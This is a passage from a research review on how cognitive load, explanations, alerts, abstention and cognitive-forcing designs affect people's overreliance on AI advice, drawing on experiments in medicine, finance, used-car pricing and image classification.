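There is little evidence on what happens when pressure stops. Some of Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle-solvers kept hurrying after the time pressure ended. A shortage alone doesn't explain this, which suggests that people settle into a way of working and don't reconsider it each time conditions change. However, time pressure isn't the same as a second task, and the researchers didn't examine whether people still believed advice they had accepted earlier. Finding that they did would most clearly support default acceptance.

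### Prescribers who made errors under lower load

If load causes automation bias, people who make automation-bias errors should have a higher load than people who avoid them. An Australian team tested this with 120 medical students, who prescribed medicines for written cases in a simulated electronic system. Sometimes the system gave correct safety alerts, sometimes it gave false alerts or missed a real danger, and sometimes it gave no alerts. The researchers also varied the complexity of the cases and interrupted some students.

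Incorrect decision support raised omission errors, in which students overlooked a dangerous prescription, by a quarter to a third compared with no support. Students also acted on false alerts in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the condition. But neither complexity nor interruptions affected automation bias.

The team published a separate analysis of cognitive load in 2018. They had expected high load to cause automation bias, but students who made omission errors had experienced lower load than those who didn't (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*).

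This result makes sense if load is partly a consequence of checking. A student who looks up every drug interaction works harder than one who assumes a prescription is safe because the system gives no alert, and is more likely to notice a danger. The 2019 analysis by Lyell and colleagues supports this reading. Students checked drug references less when they had decision support, and when that support was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

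The prescribing results fit the effort account better than the capacity account, because the students who erred seem to have had spare attention they didn't use. But the results don't show that adding work would have prevented errors, because the study compared students who made errors with students who didn't, and load measured during a task reflects both the demands on people and the effort they choose to make. The results also concern errors of omission, whereas the insurance reviewer makes errors of commission.

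### More thinking and better decisions

The capacity and effort accounts both assume that people who think more about advice will accept less of it when it is wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, extend this assumption to learning. They expected that if support made people think, it would reduce overreliance and also help them learn the task, since people learn little from information they don't think about.

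The researchers trained software to choose among four kinds of AI assistance for each decision, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help only when people asked for it. They used reinforcement learning, a method that finds out from past results which action leads to the most reward in each situation. They trained the software on data from 142 people who had chosen exercises for fictional clients. One version was rewarded when people made accurate decisions, and another when people later answered questions correctly without AI. The researchers then tested these versions in experiments with 316 and 964 people.

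People who used the version trained for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people with any other support, including the version trained for learning. This is hard to explain if mental engagement is the main route to both accuracy and learning, because the support that taught people most should then also have come close to making their decisions most accurate. The learning version produced significantly more learning than the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys thinking.

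Neither measure captures the assumption exactly. Learning is an indirect sign of engagement, and accuracy depends on accepting correct advice as well as rejecting wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the weak learning results to a shortage of known techniques for helping people learn from AI. Still, the experiments show why better decisions don't prove that people checked the advice more closely. Software that withholds the AI's recommendation when the AI is uncertain can prevent people from accepting wrong advice without making them think harder about the advice they see.

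The study also complicates the idea that people accept AI advice to save effort. When help was available on request, people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for it, while those with a high need for cognition were more than twice as likely to ask. Requesting and reading advice takes effort, so people who dislike mental effort may find it easiest to keep their own first answer.

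## Do explanations help loaded users spot wrong advice?

An explanation can help the insurance reviewer catch a wrong recommendation, but it can also make her more likely to accept one. Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim for a ruined floor because the policy excludes slow leaks and the plumber's report on page 3 describes one. This explanation serves as evidence, since she can check page 3 instead of searching the whole file. If the explanation is only that the claim resembles many the company has refused, she has nothing to check, but she may still accept the recommendation because having an explanation makes the system seem competent.

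On the effort account, a user checks a recommendation when qB > k, where q is her estimate of the chance that a check will expose a mistake, B is the benefit of correcting it, and k is the effort of checking. Evidence lowers k, while a sign of competence lowers q, and a single explanation can do both. Suppose, with invented figures, that correcting a wrong recommendation saves her ten minutes later and that she expects one recommendation in ten to be wrong. A check is then worth one minute to her. She won't spend three minutes reading the file, but she will spend 30 seconds on page 3. If the explanation's confident wording also persuades her that only one recommendation in fifty is wrong, a check is worth 12 seconds, and she skips even page 3.

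Cognitive load could make users more likely to accept a recommendation that comes with reasons, because noticing the reasons takes almost no attention, while checking them takes some. Load could also make good evidence more useful, because a busy reviewer may have time to read one page but not the whole file.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld concluded in 2024 that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. Their reason, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), is that an explanation is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject the answer. The maze experiments fit this argument, since highlighted paths, which were easy to check, reduced overreliance on hard mazes, while written directions did not seem to help.

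Many explanations give people details they can check, but checking them doesn't show whether the answer is right. If an AI values a car highly because of its low mileage, a buyer can confirm the mileage and still not know whether the price is fair.

### Used cars and reasons that can't be checked

Mishra and colleagues studied judgments of used-car prices, which, unlike mazes, have no visible right answer. They showed 240 people 16 online car listings each and asked whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. An AI system based on GPT-5.1 gave advice on every listing and was right on 12 of the 16, according to three car experts. Half of the participants also saw short written reasons for the advice. The system was multi-modal, meaning it combined different kinds of input. Independently of whether they saw these reasons, half of the participants also saw what the system had concluded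 from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, so the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

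The table converts these rates, and those for the separate assessments, into signal-detection measures.

| What participants saw | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.699 | 0.600 | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Explanation | 0.746 | 0.623 | 0.35 | −0.49 |
| Overall advice only | 0.698 | 0.581 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Separate assessments as well | 0.747 | 0.642 | 0.30 | −0.51 |

With explanations, d′ was 0.08 higher. The margin of error is roughly ±0.19 if we treat every decision as independent, so the true effect could be a slight loss or a modest gain. Even with the largest gain, people would distinguish correct from incorrect advice only weakly. The separate assessments left d′ almost unchanged and made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice. Participants never recorded an answer before seeing the advice, so these figures include cases where they would have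 agreed with the AI anyway.

Explanations made people's decisions more accurate by about 2.9 percentage points. We can reproduce this figure from the acceptance rates. Three-quarters of the advice was correct, and explanations raised acceptance of correct advice by 4.7 points and of wrong advice by 2.3 points. The separate assessments raised acceptance by 4.9 and 6.1 points, for a net accuracy gain of about 2.2 points. Whether making people more accepting improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If it had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, explanations would still have raised accuracy by about 1.2 points, but the separate assessments would have lowered it by 0.6 points. Participants who saw both features were right 66.9% of the time, and would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

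Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its two assessments agreed, which meant agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. People still took it as a sign of competence. When they could see that the assessments agreed, they accepted 80.0% of correct advice instead of 70.8%, and 75.0% of wrong advice instead of 62.5%. Seeing the assessments conflict had almost no effect on acceptance.

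Outside the experiment, agreement between two assessments may well indicate that advice is sound, so following it would be reasonable. But in the experiment both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Participants also received no feedback on their answers, so they couldn't learn that agreement was no sign that the advice was right.

These results came from participants who weren't busy. They had no second task, and each listing stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds, so they couldn't save much time by accepting the advice at a glance. Mishra and colleagues did not vary task load and asked about it only after the last listing.

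### Switching to the wrong answer

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted how often an AI's advice led people to give up a correct answer, which the car-price figures above can't show. In their study, 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and then decided again. Of these, 102 also saw how much each feature of the car had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. The researchers altered some of the AI's input data to produce clear errors, so that it was right on only half of the cars.

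On average, each participant switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 0.6 times. These averages alone don't show that participants were bad at telling right advice from wrong, because people whose initial answers are more often right than wrong have more chances to switch to a wrong one.

Seeing explanations was only weakly correlated with making harmful or helpful switches. The correlation was 0.105 for harmful switches, which is not statistically significant in a sample of 200, and 0.039 for helpful ones.

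The researchers' main claim is that perceived transparency, or how clearly people felt they understood the AI's reasoning, has two opposing effects. It directly helps people reject bad advice, but it also makes them more likely to accept it by increasing their trust and weakening their sense of responsibility. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. After the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful switches (p = 0.045).

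This describes the two roles of an explanation well, but the evidence for it is weak. Matschak and colleagues assigned explanations at random, but participants rated trust, responsibility and perceived transparency only after finishing the twelve cars. Someone who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent because they had followed it. Trust and perceived transparency were also closely correlated (0.77), so their effects are hard to separate. Before any adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful switches.

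The estimated link from explanations to harmful switches through perceived transparency is also very weak. In the researchers' model, explanations raised perceived transparency by 0.192, and the total link from perceived transparency to harmful switches was 0.173. The product is about 0.03, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

Matschak and colleagues report that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but not helpful ones. However, the total link between perceived transparency and switching was practically the same for helpful switches (0.174) as for harmful ones. People who felt they understood the AI changed their minds more often in both directions. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues' participants accepted more advice, both right and wrong, after seeing the assessments agree.

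### Reasons that don't match the advice

If people use explanations as evidence, a faulty explanation should make them suspicious. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave some people faulty explanations. Their 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group of 40 worked alone, a second saw the AI's answer, a third saw the answer with a correct explanation, and a fourth saw it with an explanation that didn't fit, such as one that supported the answer "Art Nouveau" by pointing to features typical of Art Deco. Participants could check by opening a description of the three styles at any time.

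Because the AI's answer was always correct, the experiment can't show whether explanations help people catch wrong advice. Accuracy in the three groups with AI only shows how much correct advice they accepted.

| Group | Accuracy with AI | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| With correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| With incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% |

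People who saw incorrect explanations accepted correct advice less often than people who saw correct explanations (p = 0.021), but not significantly less often than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.293). Rejecting correct advice is underreliance, although Spitzer and colleagues interpret the extra rejections as a sign of overreliance.

The small gap between incorrect explanations and no explanations suggests that most people went by the AI's answer and gave little weight to whether the reasons supported it. They accepted the answer 86% of the time when the reasons didn't match it, a problem a careful reviewer would hope to notice. Accepting it may have been right for people who could see for themselves that the building was Art Nouveau, but the group without AI was correct only 61% of the time, so many could not.

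The researchers were mainly interested in learning. They took the term "misinformation effect" from memory research, where it means that false information given after an event distorts people's memory of it. When participants later classified new buildings alone, those who had seen incorrect explanations scored about nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.085). Those who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well as people who had seen only the AI's answers, so the results are at least as consistent with correct explanations helping as with incorrect ones hurting.

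### Counterfactuals and the average effect

Some kinds of explanation may work better than others. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. They compared no AI, AI without explanations, and AI with one of four kinds of explanation: similar past cases, the features that mattered most, rules, and counterfactuals. A counterfactual describes a change that would alter the AI's answer, such as an extra $5,000 of income that would turn a rejection into an approval.

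Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, but these explanations raised overall accuracy. When the AI was right, they also increased reliance and lowered cognitive load. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy compared with the other conditions.

If people rely on the AI more when it is right, that doesn't necessarily mean they are better at telling right advice from wrong. It's also not obvious why counterfactuals would help people check a loan decision. They can know that a higher income would have changed the AI's answer without knowing whether this applicant will repay. But a counterfactual might still prompt them to ask a useful question, like whether the AI's income cut-off is sensible for someone with no debts.

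Other experiments give little support for a special benefit from counterfactuals. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. Its comparison of AI advice with and without explanations covered 7,706 participants. Counterfactuals had an average effect of −0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.21), measured as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The average effect was 0.11 for features and 0.07 for similar examples, and the three types did not differ significantly.

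Across all types, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). That would be about one percentage point in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, where people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. The average was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero.

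Even this small benefit may not come from people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Haag analysed accuracy, and explanations that only make people readier to accept advice will raise accuracy whenever the AI is right more often than its users. The meta-analysis therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much current explanations help with the average classification task, but it doesn't show whether they help people spot errors. Explanations may still help a lot on some tasks, as they did on the hard mazes.

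### Do explanations add to the load?

In *Don't be Fooled*, correct explanations gave participants more to read than the AI's answer alone, but average load ratings were about the same (28.3 and 28.8 out of 100). Ratings were higher with incorrect explanations (33.6) and highest without AI (35.4). Reasons that don't fit may take more effort to make sense of than reasons that do. But participants gave these ratings only once, at the end, after they had also classified buildings alone, and each group had only 40 people.

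Spitzer and colleagues attribute poorer learning to the higher load, but their data show only a weak association between load ratings and later scores (p = 0.097). People who had learned less may instead have found the final test harder.

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnosed breast cancer from ultrasound images in five stages of ten images each. They first worked alone, then saw the AI's diagnosis. Later stages added the probability of each diagnosis, then the suspected location of the tumour, and finally areas marked with high or low confidence. The clinicians reported more stress with some of these features.

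Every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so the most detailed explanations always came last, after clinicians had diagnosed 40 images. Fatigue could have raised stress in the later stages, and practice could have hidden some of the explanations' negative effects. Agreeing with the AI was also quicker, because clinicians had to enter their own diagnosis only if they disagreed.

Rezaeian and colleagues also found that high confidence scores led to overreliance and less accurate diagnoses, while low scores made clinicians agree with the AI less and take longer. A confidence score takes almost no effort to read, but it doesn't describe the tissue in the image, so it can't make the diagnosis easier to verify. It can help clinicians spot doubtful cases, but only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

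An explanation's format also affects how demanding it is. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners each diagnose 40 simulated lung cases. The AI explained its diagnosis with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Doctors reported the lowest load with decision trees, took longest with flowcharts, and trusted the AI most when it used highlighted text. The format did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy.

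Every case came with an explanation, so the experiment can compare explanation formats but can't show whether explanations add load. It was also unlikely to find a difference in accuracy, because doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Chu and colleagues did find that the format doctors trusted most was neither the least demanding nor clearly the most accurate, which is a reason not to choose a format by asking users which one they trust.

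In a 2023 experiment on medical images, which Haag discusses, Herm found a similar result on effort. People reported less mental effort and performed better with explanations of why the AI had reached its answer than with explanations of how the model worked or what would change its answer (counterfactuals). This seems to conflict with Cau and Spano's finding that counterfactuals lowered load. But the two tasks differed, and Cau and Spano found the reduction when the AI was right, so people may have felt less load because they agreed with the AI and stopped deliberating. Among the medical students who prescribed with alerts, those who missed dangerous prescriptions had also experienced lower load than those who caught them.

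Spitzer, Rezaeian, Chu and their colleagues all measured load by asking people to rate it. White and colleagues' chatbot experiment suggests that such ratings may miss some of the load that explanations add.

### Explanations and load in the same experiment

Very little of this evidence comes from experiments that deliberately kept people busy. The car-price experiments did not vary load. The studies of buildings, loans, breast cancer and lung disease measured load but did not vary it either. Measuring load can show that an explanation is tiring to use, but not how it would affect someone who is already busy, because a high load rating may reflect careful checking, a confusing explanation or a hard case.

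Alami and colleagues varied workload, but all of their drone operators worked with explanations. Zhang and colleagues' EEG experiment compared advice with and without heatmaps and found no significant benefit from the heatmaps at either level of workload. However, the high workload came mostly from hard images.

Haduong and Smith's later hotel-review experiment comes closest to a direct comparison, because the harm from its 30-second limit was clearest when people also saw explanations. People may have spent their limited time reading explanations that couldn't settle whether a review was fake. That would make explanations a burden under pressure, though a deadline cuts reading time and a second task may not.

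The result also doesn't rule out a benefit from explanations that people can verify quickly. If the insurance reviewer has 30 seconds between calls, a reference to page 3 may let her make a check she would otherwise skip. The hotel reviews offered no such quick check, and the mazes, which did, came without a deadline or a second task. An experiment that combined quick checks with time pressure or a second task would need many participants. With 240 people, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.7 points between people with and without explanations. A similar experiment would need about four times as many people to detect a difference of that size in how much explanations help busy and unhurried people.

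## When do loaded users rely on advice less?

The insurance reviewer's system gives her an answer she can accept with one click. Suppose it also interrupts her with pop-up reminders, such as one to request a second repair estimate. Following that advice takes much more work than closing the pop-up. She may be more likely to close it when she is busier, in which case load would make her rely on the advice less. Doctors see many alerts of this kind, and in a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

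### Alert fatigue

Hospitals often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that covers two ideas. Clinicians may get too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest (overload), or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times (desensitisation). Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both ideas in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software showed about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

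Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in the acceptance rate. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was associated with a 10% fall. There was little evidence that clinicians became desensitised to reminders over time. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had an acceptance rate that peaked early and then dropped, and patients who came in later had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

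The number of patients or visits a clinician had per year made no difference. This is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter, because yearly totals mostly reflect how much someone worked at the organisation. A part-time doctor would count as lightly loaded even during a very busy afternoon. The records didn't include interruptions or time pressure.

The 30% fall may reflect clinicians' limited time rather than less attention to each reminder. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she had time to act on only a fixed number, one more reminder would lower her acceptance rate by 24% (3.2/4.2 = 0.76). The 95% confidence interval for the actual fall was 18% to 40%, so the data fit this explanation.

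Clinicians may also override a repeated reminder because they have already decided, for example, that the patient doesn't need a test. When they had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. Nobody judged whether the overrides were correct, so the low acceptance rates don't show underreliance, and there is no way to calculate d′.

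### When ignoring advice is cheapest

An alert that interrupts work competes for attention with the user's task. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the resuscitation status, which was not a priority then. The same clinician wanted an alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because doctors spend much of the day keeping track of such things. That alert would reduce the load on the doctor's attention.

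A small extension of the effort account shows how load can push reliance in either direction. Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is correct, without further checking. Compared with rejecting the advice, following it gains her G if it is correct and costs her L if it is wrong. Following takes time t₁, rejecting takes time t₂, and w is how much each second of her time is worth. She follows the advice when

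pG − (1 − p)L > w(t₁ − t₂)

A heavier load raises w because the user has other uses for each second. She then needs a better reason to follow the advice if following it takes longer than rejecting it, but a weaker reason is enough if following is quicker.

Suppose, with invented figures, that following a reminder saves the reviewer 180 seconds of later work if it is right (G) and loses her 120 seconds if it is wrong (L). She thinks a reminder has a 60% chance of being right, so following it saves her 60 seconds on average. Following it also takes 45 seconds longer than closing the pop-up. She follows it when w is 1, but not when load raises w to 2, because the extra time then counts as 90 seconds.

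She also gives a recommendation on a claim only a 30% chance of being right, which makes following it worth −30 seconds. But accepting it is 25 seconds quicker than entering her own decision, so she rejects it when w is 1 and accepts it when w is 2. In both examples, load changes her response bias (c) but not her discrimination (d′).

The difference may help explain why busy drone operators followed more alerts while clinicians ignored theirs, since automatic rerouting made it easier for the operators to respond.

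### Advice that takes work to use

Even advice that gives a ready answer can take a lot of effort to use if people have to process a lot of information first. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments comparing how far people followed identical advice from an algorithm and from a person. People generally gave the algorithm's advice more weight. Telling them about its prediction errors in aggregate did not reduce this preference, but presenting its performance in a more elaborate format did.

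You et al. suggest that the elaborate format plausibly imposed more cognitive load, which made people less likely to take the advice. Alternatively, the details may have made the algorithm's mistakes more vivid. The preference for algorithmic advice was also weaker among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the load explanation if those people are less willing to work through the advice.

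*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a similar problem in an experiment on diabetes management. Charts of past performance improved people's accuracy only marginally, which the paper attributes to the extra load of processing the charts. This result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show that people accepted less advice.

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed a more serious version of the problem among radiologists in a hospital. The AI tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments and came without explanations, which left the radiologists less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly worked through the disagreements and used the AI's results in their final judgments, which took considerable effort when they were already overextended. Radiologists in the breast cancer and bone age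 departments either regularly ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection. Both responses avoid the work of resolving a disagreement, so users don't necessarily reject burdensome advice.

### When the AI withholds some advice

If people tire of weighing advice, giving them less of it might make them more receptive to the rest. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in a personal finance experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Abstention means that an AI withholds advice on some cases.

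The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement. Every decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI advised selectively. On two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, this group saw only a message that no advice was available. On the last two decisions, both groups received a recommendation to switch to a good option they had not chosen. The main outcome was how often they switched.

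After the eight decisions, participants answered three questions on a five-point scale about the mental demands they had experienced. Wolczynski and colleagues call these demands cognitive burden. They compared the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest with everyone else.

| Group | Acceptance, always advised → some advice withheld | Burden, always advised → some advice withheld |
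|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% → 53.3% | 2.64 → 2.14 |
| Everyone else | 73.4% → 68.1% | 2.81 → 2.81 |

The effect on acceptance differed significantly between the two groups (p = 0.016), while the small fall among the non-experts could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that people who consider themselves experts already have an answer they believe in, so reconciling each recommendation with it is extra work, which withholding advice spares them. People who feel less competent find the decision itself demanding and want help with it, so withholding advice doesn't make their task easier.

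Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in experts' acceptance of advice rather than raised it above its starting level. When their first answers were wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time before abstention began in the other group and 41% afterwards. In the abstention group, the rates were 61% and 67%. These percentages come from only 182 answers, and the drop from 57% to 41% was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.082).

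The evidence that burden caused the difference is weaker. The researchers estimated that reduced burden accounted for 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance among experts, out of a total difference of about 15. They found almost no remaining direct effect of abstention, but their model assumed this effect was the same for experts and non-experts, so a rise in one group and a fall in the other could have cancelled out. People also rated their burden after making their decisions, and those who had accepted the advice may have remembered the task as easier.

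The AI never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether abstention improved discrimination.

### Long series of similar cases

Reducing the reviewer's other work won't necessarily make her check more, because she may also lose interest after dozens of similar claims. Low load was associated with missed dangers in the prescribing experiment, but it isn't enough to cause them, since people who only had to watch the gauges in the 1993 experiment did well.

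Many experiments on AI advice give people long series of similar tasks, which might produce overreliance. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked 47 participants to identify people's occupations from 50 short biographies. The AI's answer appeared above each biography and was wrong once in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 in one session, while others did ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Half of the conditions included highlighted words as explanations.

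As they worked through the series, people generally spent less time on each biography and accepted more advice, including wrong advice. The study's regression lines give rough estimates of these changes for people who worked in a single session without highlighting.

| Point in the series | H | F | d′ | c | Seconds per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 24 |
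| End | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.92 | −0.71 | 10 |

By these estimates, people became more willing to accept advice but no worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. They spent less time reading, but practice may have partly made up for that. The figures are imprecise because each of the four conditions had only about a dozen people. They also include cases where people would have agreed with the AI anyway.

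Splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance. It was higher on average in the short sessions, although the difference was not significant when the researchers compared individual participants. People in the short-session group complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome. Zhang and colleagues also note that people may have come to trust the AI more over time, regardless of the study's design. They didn't measure boredom or load, so the experiment doesn't establish that monotony caused the change.

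### What predicts the direction

The effect of load depends partly on who has to act. *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* (Kim, Day and colleagues, 2018) studied 11 primary-care practices where doctors normally had to remember to order flu vaccinations. Across three flu seasons, the practices ordered vaccinations for about 44% of eligible patients seen at 8 am and 32% of those seen at 4 pm. In the third season, three practices began prompting medical assistants to accept or cancel an order before the patient saw the doctor, who then only had to review and sign it. Their order rate rose by 9.5 percentage points relative to the other practices.

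An earlier version had also prompted the doctors, who reported alert fatigue and were unsure whether they or the assistants should respond. Moving the work to the assistants raised the number of orders at every hour, but orders still declined as the day went on. Each practice chose whether to adopt the prompts, so other differences between practices could explain some of the gain.

The default also matters. In *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making*, 20 physicians as a group tended to order fewer tests in the last hour of the day than in the first. If a doctor does nothing, there is no test. But Kim and colleagues cite research by Linder and colleagues in which inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions became more common as clinic sessions went on. Writing a prescription may end a visit sooner than explaining why the patient doesn't need one.

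The same difference could help explain why acceptance moved in opposite directions in the finance and biography experiments. In the finance experiment, the participant's own answer was already filled in when the AI's advice appeared, while in the biography experiment the AI's answer came first. People may have tended to keep whichever answer they had first, as under time pressure.

Users are also more likely to ignore advice if they have seen it fail. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms or turn them off, including some that might have signalled a real deterioration. Users may not react this way to an AI that is wrong just as often if they rarely learn of its errors. For example, a wrongly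 refused insurance claim may come back months later to a different employee.

Confident users are more likely to reject advice, even when they would do better to take it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people who made forecasts professionally relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In the finance experiment, people's opinion of their own expertise predicted how they responded to abstention, but their accuracy did not (all p > 0.27).

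## Which changes help people judge AI advice under load?

The insurance company could display a warning about AI mistakes above every recommendation. Its reviewer might then accept fewer wrong recommendations only because she had become stricter about all of them. Under load, the invented reviewer accepted 95% of correct recommendations and 75% of wrong ones. If the warning returned her response bias to its level without load but left her discrimination unchanged, those figures would fall to 84% and 51%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she would reject 24 more wrong recommendations in every thousand claims, but also 99 more correct ones.

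Evaluating a remedy requires measuring three things: how much wrong advice people accept with it, how much correct advice they accept, and how much time or effort it adds. Added time matters most to busy people, who have to take it from something else. Researchers have tested most remedies only on people with a single task and no deadline, so good results may not hold for people under load.

### Making people think before they accept

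Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general view of the AI's competence, so an interface would have to push them to think about individual recommendations.

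In an online experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In two ordinary designs, its advice and explanation appeared immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one showed the advice only on request, another asked people to answer before seeing it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

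When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs (p = 0.003). Overall accuracy in picking the ingredient was 56% with the ordinary designs and 57% with the forcing designs, and we can use these figures to work out how often people accepted correct advice.

| Design | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.22 | −0.47 |
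| Forcing | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.19 |

These rough estimates suggest that forcing made people somewhat better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and also less willing to accept either. Overall accuracy barely changed because it fell on the meals the AI got right about as much as it rose on the meals the AI got wrong. On the meals the AI got wrong, people picked the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 8% with the ordinary designs and 27% with forcing, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from wrong advice.

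People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones but not as more difficult. Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition. That was true for the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, but people with a low need for cognition gained nearly as much in picking the ingredient to replace. Nobody in the experiment had a second task or a deadline, so we can't tell from it whether forcing helps people under load.

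### Partial explanations and prompts

A milder form of cognitive forcing leaves gaps in the explanation for people to fill in. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. They asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestions came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one.

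People relied less on wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, but full explanations worked better still. If people benefited mainly from the effort of filling gaps, partial explanations should have worked best. On tasks like these, where people can check the answer, giving them all the evidence seems to help more, as highlighted paths did in the mazes. A shorter explanation might still suit someone with little time to read, but the experiments varied the explanations, not how busy people were. People may also have become stricter about all suggestions, including correct ones.

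Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing exercises on longer AI output. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, one group chose a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked to continue.

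The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and wrongly criticised the fewest sound drafts. It overrelied significantly less than the group that imagined a failed step (p = 0.008), but not significantly less than the group with no exercise. Participants nevertheless considered the failed-step exercise more helpful.

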